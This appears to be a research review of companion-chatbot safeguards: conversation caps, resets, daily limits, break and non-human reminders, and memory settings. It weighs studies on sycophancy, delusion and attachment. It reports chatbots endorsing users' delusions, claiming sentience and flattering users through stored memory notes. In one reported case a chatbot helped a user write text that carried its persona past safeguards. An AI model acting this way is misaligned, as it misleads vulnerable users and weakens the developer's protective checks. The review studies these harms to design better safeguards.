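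The same pattern appears in conversations about delusions. In Shimgekar and colleagues' simulated conversations, which were all the same length, delusion-related language increased only for some users. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 distressed users in 16-exchange conversations, once with a delusion and once without. In the delusional conversations, the longer a chatbot had gone along with the user's premises, the less likely it was to direct the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). In the conversations without a delusion, going along with them was associated with slightly more help (+0.26). It is harder for a chatbot to recommend a doctor after accepting that the user's medication is part of a conspiracy than after accepting that the user has lost their job.

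The number of turns only roughly indicates whether a conversation's history is dangerous, so a cap will stop many long chats whose length was doing no harm.

### Direct tests of a fresh start

If the conversation history causes the problem, removing it should restore the model's normal behaviour. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested this in conversations where pressure from the user had led a model towards a false claim, comparing several remedies across 14 pairs of conditions.

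| Remedy | Pairs in which normal behaviour returned |
|---|---|
| Delete the history | 14 of 14 |
| Cut the history short | 14 of 14 |
| Replace the history with a reconstruction of the facts | 12 of 14 |
| Replace the history with a neutral summary | 11 of 14 |

Adding an instruction to correct course often failed when the conversation history remained in place. Deleting only the message with the strongest pressure also helped little. The average gap from normal behaviour was 0.462 with the full history and 0.408 without that message, a difference well within the margin of error. A "reset" button that only tells the model to start afresh may therefore achieve little.

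This is the best direct evidence for a forced fresh start, but it covers only the model's behaviour immediately after the reset. A user who returns to the same claim can begin the pressure again. With only 14 pairs, the difference between deleting the history and summarising it could be due to chance. Added instructions failed, which seems to conflict with Prasad's success with inserted corrections. Prasad's corrections may have established a pattern of disagreement, whereas an instruction leaves the pattern of agreement in place.

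DelusionEval cites the study by Aquilina and colleagues for its tests of interventions, but none of those interventions cleared the conversation history. They changed how the model prepared its reply, for example by making it assess the user's distress first. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 already scored close to the safest possible, so the researchers tried the interventions on four weaker open models. Only one intervention significantly reduced endorsement of delusions relative to its effect in ordinary distress. It had the model check for delusional beliefs and then write itself advice on how to respond.

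One of the interventions is relevant to starting a new chat with a summary. When the models summarised the conversation before each reply, with the history still in place, the odds that they would direct the user to help fell by 39%. They also endorsed delusions somewhat more, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion. *Reset Is Not Recovery* reported better results with neutral summaries that replaced the history. A developer who carries a summary into a new chat should therefore delete the old messages and check that the summary doesn't present the user's beliefs as facts.

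### Long chats and harmful behaviour in real logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. DelusionEval's excerpts come from these transcripts. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the remainder of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the remainder was more than 50% longer.

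The analysis shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, but not that romance keeps people talking. It held constant how far through the conversation each message came, as a share of the total length. The remaining length is the total length multiplied by the share still to come, so the analysis mostly compares the total lengths of conversations. Romantic messages would also be more common in long conversations if romance began only after several hundred messages. Moore and colleagues accept both that these topics may prolong conversations and that safeguards against them may weaken as conversations grow.

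DelusionEval kept the user's latest message the same and changed only the history before it, so it provides some evidence that long histories make replies worse. The replies may also make chats longer. If longer chats produce more affectionate replies, and those replies keep the user talking, a cap would interrupt the loop, but a limit on the chatbot's affection might prevent it from starting. Only an experiment that randomly assigned caps to people could show how much each effect contributes, and none of these studies did that.

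In the logs, 14 of the 19 harmed users had already started new chats many times, with between 50 and 984 separate conversations each. The median conversation had 14 messages, so a cap of 100 would not have affected most of them. One user had 551 conversations, half of them with eight messages or fewer, and still developed delusions. Starting a new chat is therefore not enough by itself, although persistent memory may have carried material between some of these chats. However, each of the 14 also had at least one conversation of more than 550 messages, so the logs are equally consistent with very long chats having caused the harm.

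A cap removes the history from the context, but a determined user can also put it back by hand. One participant asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, pasted it into new chats and kept refining it. The chatbot then told the user that the text had produced "emergent behavior". Others developed rituals and coded messages to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot.

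For these users, a reset could strengthen their delusions. Many feared that someone would erase a companion they believed was unique and conscious, and Moore and colleagues thought that this fear fuelled delusions about AI developers. One participant came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and wanted to kill its employees. To such a user, a notice that the chat has ended could look like proof that the developer had erased the companion. A developer could soften the loss by warning users in advance and letting them reread the old chat, but they could then paste its text into a new one.

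## Limiting daily use, with breaks and reminders

A turn cap ends one conversation, but the user can start another straight away. To reduce total use, a product has to count time across conversations or persuade the user to stop.

A hard daily limit makes the chatbot unavailable once an account has used up its minutes. It is meant to free time for sleep, schoolwork and other people. The limit helps only if time with the chatbot does harm and the user doesn't spend it on another app instead.

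A suggested break leaves the decision to the user. It can help people notice that they have lost track of time in a long chat and stop, but it can do little for someone who knows how late it is and wants to continue.

A notice that the chatbot is not human is meant to make people less attached to it by keeping them aware that it is a machine. People who never forgot this learn nothing new from the notice.

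New York and California already require such notices, although researchers know little about their effects. The evidence on daily usage time is somewhat better, and the most detailed evidence comes from the MIT and OpenAI trial.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to nine groups of about 109 people, one for each combination of format and topic. Participants talked to ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They received a personal topic each day, received a non-personal topic each day, or could talk about anything. Everyone got daily reminders to talk, and the trial produced more than 300,000 messages.

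Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use (roughly, use that is hard to control or interferes with daily life). At the end of the month, participants were on average less lonely but socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused these changes or they would have happened anyway.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports that, at equal amounts of daily use, people in both voice conditions (neutral and engaging) were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people who typed. These advantages faded among people who talked for longer, especially with the neutral voice. Participants with high dependence scores early in the trial improved more with the engaging voice than with text. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's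 voice mode, so some of the benefit may have come from novelty.

Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent. Socialising declined less in the non-personal groups, although heavy use in those groups was associated with more dependence. The differences between kinds of conversation were small. The strongest, for non-personal topics and socialising, had a coefficient of 0.05, or a correlation of about 0.05.

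Daily time spent using the chatbot had the most consistent association with bad outcomes. With every mode and kind of conversation, people who used it more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with more problematic use, and they socialised less. This result seems to support a daily limit.

### Does more time cause the harm?

Participants chose how long to talk, so the extra time may not have caused the harm. A break-up in the second week, for example, might have led someone to talk to ChatGPT every evening and also left them lonelier at the end of the month. A daily limit would have shortened those chats without addressing the break-up.

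Fang and colleagues controlled for participants' initial loneliness, which strongly predicted their loneliness at the end (coefficient 0.877). This accounts for people who were lonely all along, but not for those who became lonelier during the month and talked more as a result. The problem is worse for dependence and problematic use, because these were first measured at the end of week one, so any dependence that developed in the first few days counts as part of the starting level.

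The trial also covers only light use. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. A one-hour limit would have interrupted hardly anyone, so the trial doesn't show whether such a limit works, especially for people who talk to a companion for six hours a day.

Longer studies suggest that chatbot use and loneliness influence each other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more. If both effects are real, a limit could reduce the loneliness that chatbot use adds, but it would not remove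 the disconnection that leads people to use chatbots.

Another randomised trial gives some reason to doubt that ordinary use is harmful or habit-forming. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days and found that the chatbot had no significant effect on their social health and relationships. In a survey four weeks later, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had continued their daily task after the trial, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. Most people who try a companion because a researcher asks them to don't need a daily limit. Limits are meant for people who seek out a companion themselves, and they may respond differently.

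To find out whether a limit helps, researchers would have to impose one on randomly chosen users and compare them with users without one. The daily reminders in the MIT and OpenAI trial encouraged everyone to talk more instead of limiting use.

### The trouble with comparing people at equal time

Fang and colleagues adjusted for daily use when they compared voice with text. This adjustment can introduce errors that random assignment had prevented, because the type of chatbot may itself influence how long people use it each day.

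One such error, comparing formats at equal usage time, hides harm. Suppose voice makes people talk for twice as long, and talking longer makes them more dependent. Voice then increases dependence, but the comparison removes the part of the effect that comes from longer use. A company that launched a voice mode would see the full effect.

The other error can make a useless feature look beneficial. In the invented example below, each group has 200 people, 100 of whom are going through a lonely month. Neither text nor voice changes anyone's loneliness, but voice leads more people to have long chats.

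| Daily use | Lonely people in the text group | Lonely people in the voice group |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 50 of 60 (83%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Short | 50 of 140 (36%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Everyone | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

Voice has no effect on loneliness, though it seems to reduce it among both long and short users. With text, few people who aren't lonely have long chats. With voice, many more of them do, which lowers the share of lonely people among long users. Most of the lonely people also move out of the short-use row, so their share falls there too. The bottom row, which combines users regardless of time spent, correctly shows no effect.

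Nobody knows whether this happened in the trial, and other patterns of use could cause the opposite error. But the finding that voice is better at equal time doesn't justify steering dependent users towards voice. That decision should be based on comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they talked.

### Five minutes a day and the choice of confidant

A later analysis of the same trial avoids this problem by comparing the kinds of conversation without adjusting for time spent. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked at whether participants would choose an AI, a human or both to talk to about personal issues.

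| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, start | Would choose AI, end | Would choose a human, start | Would choose a human, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the groups' different starting levels. The odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal groups as in the non-personal groups, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended groups. Preference for a human fell significantly more with personal topics than with non-personal ones. The fall with open-ended chat was smaller and could have been due to chance.

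A generous daily limit may not keep people from turning to a chatbot instead of a friend. Participants in the trial were asked to chat for only five minutes a day, and their preferences still shifted when the conversations could become personal. A limit of one or two hours would leave plenty of time for the same shift.

A single conversation can also affect people's preference for AI. In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues had people talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger. Immediately afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI for a future conversation of this kind, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. This difference may fade with time, but the month-long trial suggests that repeated conversations have a more lasting effect.

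The non-personal groups look better on this measure than on dependence. The two results are compatible because someone can miss a chatbot without wanting to discuss personal matters, such as a divorce, with it. The dependence result also concerns people who chose to use the chatbot heavily, whereas the difference in preferences came from random assignment.

Being more willing to confide in an AI is not always harmful, particularly for someone who has nobody else. Participants also reported only what they would choose, and Shi and colleagues did not track whom they actually turned to. They suggest that chatbots encourage contact with other people when a conversation becomes emotional, which would change what happens during those five minutes rather than limit the time spent.

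### Suggested breaks

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. According to Windows Report's *ChatGPT Will Now Ask You to Take Breaks in Long Conversations*, a pop-up tells the user that they have been chatting for a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. The user has to dismiss it to continue.

9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* compared ChatGPT's break reminders to those on streaming services and social networks. Without data, it was sceptical that they would work. OpenAI has since published many figures on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but public reporting on the reminders has covered their launch and not their results. The most useful figures would be how often people stop after seeing a reminder and how soon they come back.

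The second figure matters because a break can shorten a session without reducing dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, young adults who felt dependent on chatbots typically used them several times a day, and their accounts suggested that frequency of use and changes in use over time may be better signs of dependence than session length. Someone who opens the app 20 times a day for five minutes each time might never see a reminder meant for long sessions, but a daily limit would count all 100 minutes.

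OpenAI has said that it judges ChatGPT by whether people return rather than by how long they stay. A user who takes every suggested break and comes back an hour later would count as a success, even if they return so often because they are dependent on it. People can also return because a product is useful, so the company would need another measure to distinguish usefulness from dependence.

The closest field test of prompts in chatbots tested warnings about the chatbot's replies. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (*Safety Nudges*, 2026) built a browser extension that sends each exchange to a second language model, by default from a different company. If that model finds a problem, such as flattery, overconfidence or a claim to human feelings, a small label appears under the reply without stopping the conversation, and the user can click it for an explanation.

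Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the extension for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, and most found the labels clear and not very disruptive. But this awareness did not necessarily visibly change their behaviour. There were exceptions, such as a participant who noticed how many replies were flattering and stopped putting so much emotion into their messages.

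This result doesn't carry over directly to breaks. A label gives users new information about a reply and leaves them to work out what to do, whereas a break reminder gives them information they may already have and prompts one simple action. Users may find this easier, or they may close the pop-up without reading it. Elangovan and colleagues cite research that found people pay less attention to security warnings that are repeated or poorly matched to the situation. More obstructive warnings may work better, but they also annoy people who have no problem. If a reminder appears at the same interval in every long session, users may therefore start dismissing it out of habit.

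Even if the user takes a break, the chat's history stays in place. After a night's sleep, the user may be more sceptical, but the model still builds on its earlier replies. A developer could have the chatbot suggest starting a new chat after the break.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot may be ineffective or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee summarises their argument in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

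Reminders that a chatbot is not human repeat what users already know. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know this and become strongly attached anyway. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a Reddit user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year. When an update made the chatbot colder and more distant, the user felt rejected and grieved for it, despite knowing it was not human. One case can't show how common this is, but it does show that knowing a chatbot is not human is not enough to protect a user from such distress.

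Laestadius and Campos-Castillo go further and argue that the reminder could strengthen the attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them, tease them or repeat what they say at school. Confiding tends to make people feel closer to whoever is listening. A reminder that no human is listening could therefore encourage a teenager to reveal more and become more attached. According to WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, they also warn that these disclosures lack the protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

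Data from Shi and colleagues support the first part of this argument. On average, the 1,894 participants expected humans to be considerably more judgmental than an AI (a standardised difference of 0.71, medium to large). They also considered the AI slightly more confidential, which makes the lack of legal protection more worrying. The two main predictors of choosing the AI were an expectation of less judgment and beliefs about emotional support.

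Those experiments also show that a single disclosure may achieve little. The researchers told participants before the conversation whether they would be talking to a human or an AI. Talking to the AI still made participants more likely to choose an AI in future, even if they had originally wanted a human. The experiments did not test the claim that repeating the disclosure makes people confide more. People who already know they are talking to a machine may not react to a reminder at all.

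The most serious part of the argument is that reminders may cause distress. Some people take comfort from a chatbot and are also sad that it isn't human. If a lonely person's only source of support keeps telling them it is a machine, they may feel more alone. Campos-Castillo warns that, in the most extreme case, someone might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. A young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in their final message. The message is evidence that the wish can exist, but not that a reminder produced it, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo present this as a risk rather than an established effect.

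The best case for reminders comes from research on other questions. Shi and colleagues cite several studies in which people found a message less empathetic and less satisfying when a label attributed it to an AI instead of a human. Knowing that comfort comes from a machine can therefore make it less appealing. But these studies compared people who thought they were hearing from an AI with people who thought they were hearing from a person, and users of a companion app already belong to the first group.

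A notice might also reduce a chatbot's influence on users' relationships with family and friends if it made the chatbot seem less human. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had more influence on those relationships. However, the people who saw it as most humanlike tended to be those who most wanted social connection, and a line of text may not change that. The trial did not test notices, so this is speculation.

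Reminders have a clearer purpose for people who are mistaken, such as a child who thinks a person is typing the replies. A notice at the start of a conversation might be enough for them. It would do less for the users in Moore and colleagues' chat logs who thought their chatbot was conscious, because they could agree that it isn't human and still believe it is sentient. A notice saying that the chatbot has no feelings could, like a forced reset, make them more suspicious of the developer.

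Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would keep some reminders. They think a reminder is less likely to hurt someone during a less emotional conversation, and they want researchers to find out when products should send reminders. According to MSUToday (2026), they also call for research into the best wording and into how reminders affect emotional dependence.

To hold reminders back at sensitive moments, such as just after a user has written "you're the only one I can talk to", the product would have to classify messages by their meaning. It would then make the same kinds of mistakes as a content filter.

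### What limits on games suggest

China provides the largest test of time limits on a digital product. In November 2019, the government limited players under 18 to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays. Players had to register and log in under their real names, as *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* explains. The government changed the limits in 2021.

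*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* examined more than seven billion hours of playtime from one part of the games industry. After the 2019 rule, individual accounts were 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in any given week. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a change as practically meaningful only if it was at least twofold, so they did not conclude that the rule had increased heavy play. Such a high threshold could have hidden a modest reduction, but the estimate was an increase, with a margin of error of 0.001 either way. The 2021 change didn't alter the conclusion.

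The figures cover accounts in general, so a reduction among minors might not show up if adults played more. They also come from a single segment of the industry and measure playing time, not well-being. A child who plays for the same amount of time but stops playing late at night might still be better off.

For chatbots, the result mainly suggests that limits may be hard to enforce. Heavy play in the data did not fall even though a national rule required real-name logins and applied to every online game company. If only one chatbot company introduces a limit, its users can quickly switch to a competitor, and a teenager can borrow a parent's account as easily as for a game. But a companion with a year of shared history is harder to replace than a game, so a limit could reduce use more and also be more upsetting, especially for someone who regards the companion as a partner.

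South Korea's "Cinderella Act", since repealed, banned children under 16 from playing online games between midnight and 6 a.m. *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan* describes how the system cut off their connection at midnight. This kind of limit is easy to explain and directly targets lost sleep, but it doesn't cap total playing time, so a teenager could still play from the end of school until bedtime.

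A night-time limit would have a more serious drawback for chatbots than for games, because someone in distress at 3 a.m. may turn to a chatbot when everyone they know is asleep. Shi and colleagues note that people often use AI for support because no human is available. A developer who closes the chat at midnight would protect the sleep of users who are just passing the time, but would also have to give people in distress another way to reach help.

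Break prompts on streaming services and social networks are a closer match for ChatGPT's reminders, since users can dismiss both and carry on. But an interruption can give a video feed the stopping point it lacks, whereas a conversation often has a purpose. A user halfway through describing a panic attack has a reason to dismiss the prompt that someone scrolling through videos does not.

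## Turning off or clearing memory

A daily limit can end an evening's conversation, but a chatbot with persistent memory can resume it the next morning. Some designers therefore clear or turn off memory, hoping to weaken the user's attachment to the chatbot. There is better evidence that this prevents a false belief in one chat from shaping the advice in the next.

### How a chatbot remembers

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes a chatbot with memory as a system that reads selected notes. Suppose a father writes, "My sister says I'm too hard on my son, but strictness is what made me successful." A language model extracts a short note from the chat, such as "believes strict parenting leads to success", and the product stores it under his account. When he opens a new chat, the product retrieves either all his notes or those closest in meaning to his message.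 It then inserts them into the model's context, usually as a list among the developer's instructions.

Some products extract notes after every turn, and others do so at the end of a session. A product can also keep a running summary of past conversations instead of separate notes, which affects what information is kept. If the chatbot disagreed with the father, a summary may record the disagreement, whereas the note above records only his opinion.

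The wording of a note matters too. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied personal agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user and learn from past sessions. It found that once an agent rewrites a user's claim as guidance for itself, the claim is harder to control and the agent also applies it to unrelated subjects.

### The available settings

Based on interviews with users of AI companions, *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) distinguishes between permission to keep a piece of information, permission to use it and permission to mention it. Memory settings differ in which of these permissions they withdraw.

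With no memory, the product carries nothing into later chats.

A product can also save chats without building a profile. The user can reread old conversations, but the product extracts nothing from them, so a new chat starts empty. If the user reopens an old chat, its whole history returns to the context.

Expiry stops the product from using a memory after a set time, such as the twelve hours in New York's rule. It only requires tracking each memory's age, and it works well for moods, which change quickly. One interviewee was happily singing karaoke when an AI companion asked, "are you okay?", because of a low mood two days earlier. Expiry works much less well for facts that stay true for years.

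Excluding sensitive topics, such as health or politics, from memory carries the usual risks of a content filter. It also leaves plenty that a sycophantic model can use, such as a user's belief in their own professional judgement.

Users can delete notes that are wrong or unwelcome, but they first have to realise that a note is affecting the replies, and a chatbot can use a memory without mentioning it. Someone with a delusion also has little reason to delete the notes that support it. Many users will never open the settings, so the default matters, and California has a rule about it.

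### Sycophancy with memory on and off

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models by giving them about ten notes on each invented user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, the notes included a belief or self-image that should not have affected the answer. Another model judged the answers, and a case counted as a failure if any of three attempts deferred to the user's notes. The median model failed in 97.8% of these cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed in 59%.

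The researchers then removed the notes for five models, including the best and the worst. The failure rate fell substantially but still averaged about 30%. Some of the remaining failures are ordinary sycophancy, which a memory setting can't remove. Others may come from the judge, which still had the notes and could have penalised an answer that happened to match them. The true failure rate without notes may therefore be lower than 30%.

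Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, so the 97.8% is not an estimate of how often memory distorts everyday answers. They counted the worst of three attempts, which raised the rates further. GPT-5.2 failed in 36% of cases on a single attempt. The models they tested are also older than those people use now.

The content of the notes mattered more than their presence. In 50 cases, the researchers replaced the notes with those of other invented users. Failure rates, which had ranged from 59% to 100% depending on the model, fell to between 6% and 42%. So in principle, deleting the right note could achieve much of what turning off memory does.

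Finding the right note is difficult. One method inserts only notes whose meaning is close enough to the question. Raising the required similarity from 0 to 60% cut average sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having another model choose the notes left sycophancy almost unchanged, probably because the harmful notes were relevant. For example, if a user asks whether to buy a share, a note that they believe it can't lose money is relevant. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests more than relevance, including whether an agent limits a memory's influence or updates it when it should.

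#### Notes compared with the whole conversation

A chatbot's memory of a conversation can do more harm than the conversation itself. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated short chats in which a user insisted on a mistaken view and the chatbot politely corrected it. They then asked a model a multiple-choice question on the same subject, giving it either the whole chat or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from that chat. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

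The table gives the results for 200 moral dilemmas.

| Model | Whole chat | Mem0 notes | MemOS notes | Zep notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions. GPT-5.2's rate, for example, rose from 1.5% with the whole chat to 4.3% with Mem0's notes.

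The main cause was extraction. Mem0 reduced each moral conversation to one or two notes, which tended to keep the user's view and lose the chatbot's correction. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the chatbot had agreed with the user (43.7%) or challenged them (42.1%). It dropped to 6.9% when the user accepted the correction, because the user's own words then contained the right answer.

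Bensal and colleagues also tried to fix Mem0 without turning it off. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions reduced sycophancy on the moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Replacing the notes with a summary of what both sides had said reduced it to 12.8%. Accuracy on a separate test of factual recall also rose, from 73.6% to 75.7%. But the researchers expect such summaries to get worse as they accumulate, because their version had no way to reconcile new information with old.

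Extracted notes also make a cap on conversation length more likely to backfire. The cap removes the chatbot's corrections, but the notes may carry the user's mistaken view into the next chat.

Memory can also improve answers, and turning it off loses that benefit. When the user in the simulated chat was right, the stored information led models to correct their answers to 72 to 87% of the moral questions they had first got wrong.

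#### Notes from real users

Both experiments planted beliefs in the notes, whereas *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* used whatever 38 American students discussed with a chatbot over two weeks. They each sent it 90 messages on average, on topics from coursework to cooking. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

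| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the user's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

For three of the five models, a profile distilled from the chats increased sycophancy far more than the chats themselves. This agrees with Bensal and colleagues' results, but the cause may be different. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the researchers suspect this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. If so, a developer could keep the memory and change the instruction.

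The first column shows the results with memory off. GPT 4.1 Mini without memory was about as sycophantic as Gemini 2.5 Pro with a profile, so a developer who turns off memory but keeps a sycophantic model may gain little. GPT 5.1's sycophancy didn't change significantly with either kind of context, which suggests that memory doesn't have to cause harm.

In the same study, GPT 4.1 Mini could describe the political views of 71% of participants at least somewhat accurately from their chats, although few of the topics they discussed were political. A rule that excludes sensitive topics such as politics from memory would not stop a model from inferring a user's political opinions from other material.

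### Closeness, trust and disclosure

If memory makes a chatbot more agreeable, it might also make people more attached to it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested whether it affects attachment in a randomised trial at Google DeepMind, reported in September. For five days, 992 adults talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. In one group, the chatbot started afresh each day. In another, it received a summary of the earlier conversations, updated after each day. In the third, it had a profile of the user based on a questionnaire.

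After the last session, participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI. Ten of the suggestions were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Participants believed their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, so copying an impossible one was a sign that they relied on the AI too much.

The table compares memory with no memory. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small.

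| Outcome | Difference with memory | Effect size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average closeness to the chatbot | 4.18 against 4.16 | 0.03 | No detectable effect |
| Daily growth in closeness | +0.03 points | 0.03 | No detectable effect |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | +0.12 | 0.05 | No detectable effect |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | +0.48 | 0.17 | Exploratory, *p* = 0.027 |
| Daily growth in counted disclosures | +0.096 | 0.08 | Exploratory, *p* = 0.011 |
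| Average counted disclosures | 3.34 against 3.04 | 0.25 | Exploratory, *p* = 0.052 |

Closeness grew by about 0.15 points a day across all groups. Talking to the chatbot every day mattered more for closeness than whether it remembered anything.

The exploratory results are weaker evidence, because the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. Accepting plausible suggestions more often is also not harmful in itself, since those suggestions were right. It might mean that memory made people more receptive to the AI, but they did not become noticeably worse at rejecting its bad suggestions.

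The disclosure result is more worrying for privacy. A language model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts that participants revealed about themselves. The count rose by 0.156 a day without memory and by 0.252 with it, about 60% faster. From the first day to the fifth, it rose by roughly 0.4 more with memory than without. Participants whose AI had memory did not report more intimate conversations, so they may have revealed more without noticing.

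In some exploratory analyses, however, participants with memory ended the week less likely than the no-memory group to approve of seeking advice (*d* = −0.23) or care (*d* = −0.16) from chatbots.

#### What five days can't show

The trial doesn't rule out an effect on closeness. Within its margin of error, memory could increase closeness by up to about 0.09 points a day, more than half of the general daily increase. A difference of that size could matter over months, or it could fade after a week as people get used to a chatbot that remembers them.

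The researchers paid participants to discuss set topics and instructed the chatbot not to heighten emotions. They measured closeness, not emotional dependence. The memory group's chatbot was also instructed to personalise its replies, so the trial tested memory and those instructions together. On the first day, when the chatbot had nothing to remember, this group was already less willing to follow its advice than the no-memory group (*d* = −0.35).

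The study's main limitation is that it added memory for people who had just started using a chatbot, rather than removing it for people who had relied on it for a year. A reset could affect those long-term users very differently from never having had memory.

Akbulut and colleagues note that a UK trial also found that memory had no effect on social and emotional health, although it made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. One companion user told Guo and colleagues that when a character remembers without prompting, "It feels like he is a real person." People who choose companions may value memory more than paid participants do, but a few interviews can't show how common this is.

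*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) followed 19 people who used an emotional support companion for 14 days. Remembering their experiences helped the companion adapt to them, but problems arose when it forgot their corrections. Every participant's companion had memory, so the study can't show how much memory contributed to the rise in helpfulness ratings over the two weeks.

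### Why both sets of results can be true

The experiments on models measured whether memory changed an answer, while the DeepMind trial mostly measured how people felt about the chatbot. Memory can make an answer less accurate without making the user feel closer to the chatbot. The father from the earlier example might get biased advice about his son because of a stored note, yet feel no more attached to the chatbot.

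The paperclip task tested whether five days with a chatbot that has memory made people trust an AI too readily. It could not have detected whether memory made the AI's own advice worse, because everyone chose from the same prewritten suggestions, whatever their chatbot remembered.

DeepMind's chatbot also used a different kind of memory. It received a summary of the whole conversation, the format that did best in Bensal and colleagues' tests, and an instruction to use only relevant details. The trial might have turned out differently if the chatbot had received notes on only the user's side of the conversation.

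Biased advice can do harm even when a user's closeness to the AI doesn't change. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to be considerate in a conflict. Clearing memory is therefore easier to justify as a way to get more honest answers than as a way to reduce attachment. A developer who wants to reduce attachment would need a longer trial to show that clearing memory works.

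### The child with a peanut allergy

Suppose a nine-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday evening that peanuts make her throat swell. On Tuesday afternoon she asks it for a dipping sauce to make for her chicken. She knows not to eat peanut butter, but she doesn't know that satay sauce contains peanuts. If the chatbot's memories of her expire after twelve hours, it can't use what she said on Monday and may give her a recipe for satay sauce.

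A full reset prevents Monday's conversation from having any influence, good or bad, on Tuesday's. A reset with a safety exception keeps only a few facts that could prevent serious injury. The table compares two versions of each kind of reset.

| Design | What the model receives on Tuesday | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | Her request | It suggests satay |
| Full reset with a standing question | Her request and an instruction to ask about allergies before giving any recipe | The model omits the question, or she ignores it |
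| Safety exception taken from chats | Her request and an extracted note about the allergy | Extraction misses the allergy or stores too much else |
| Safety exception taken from a form | Her request and a list of allergies from a parent | The parent leaves the form blank or out of date |

Asking about allergies before every recipe also protects a child who has never mentioned an allergy, or a friend the child is cooking for. The question doesn't require storing anything, so the system could still ask it even if a law barred any use of older disclosures. But a child who is asked every time may start to say no without thinking.

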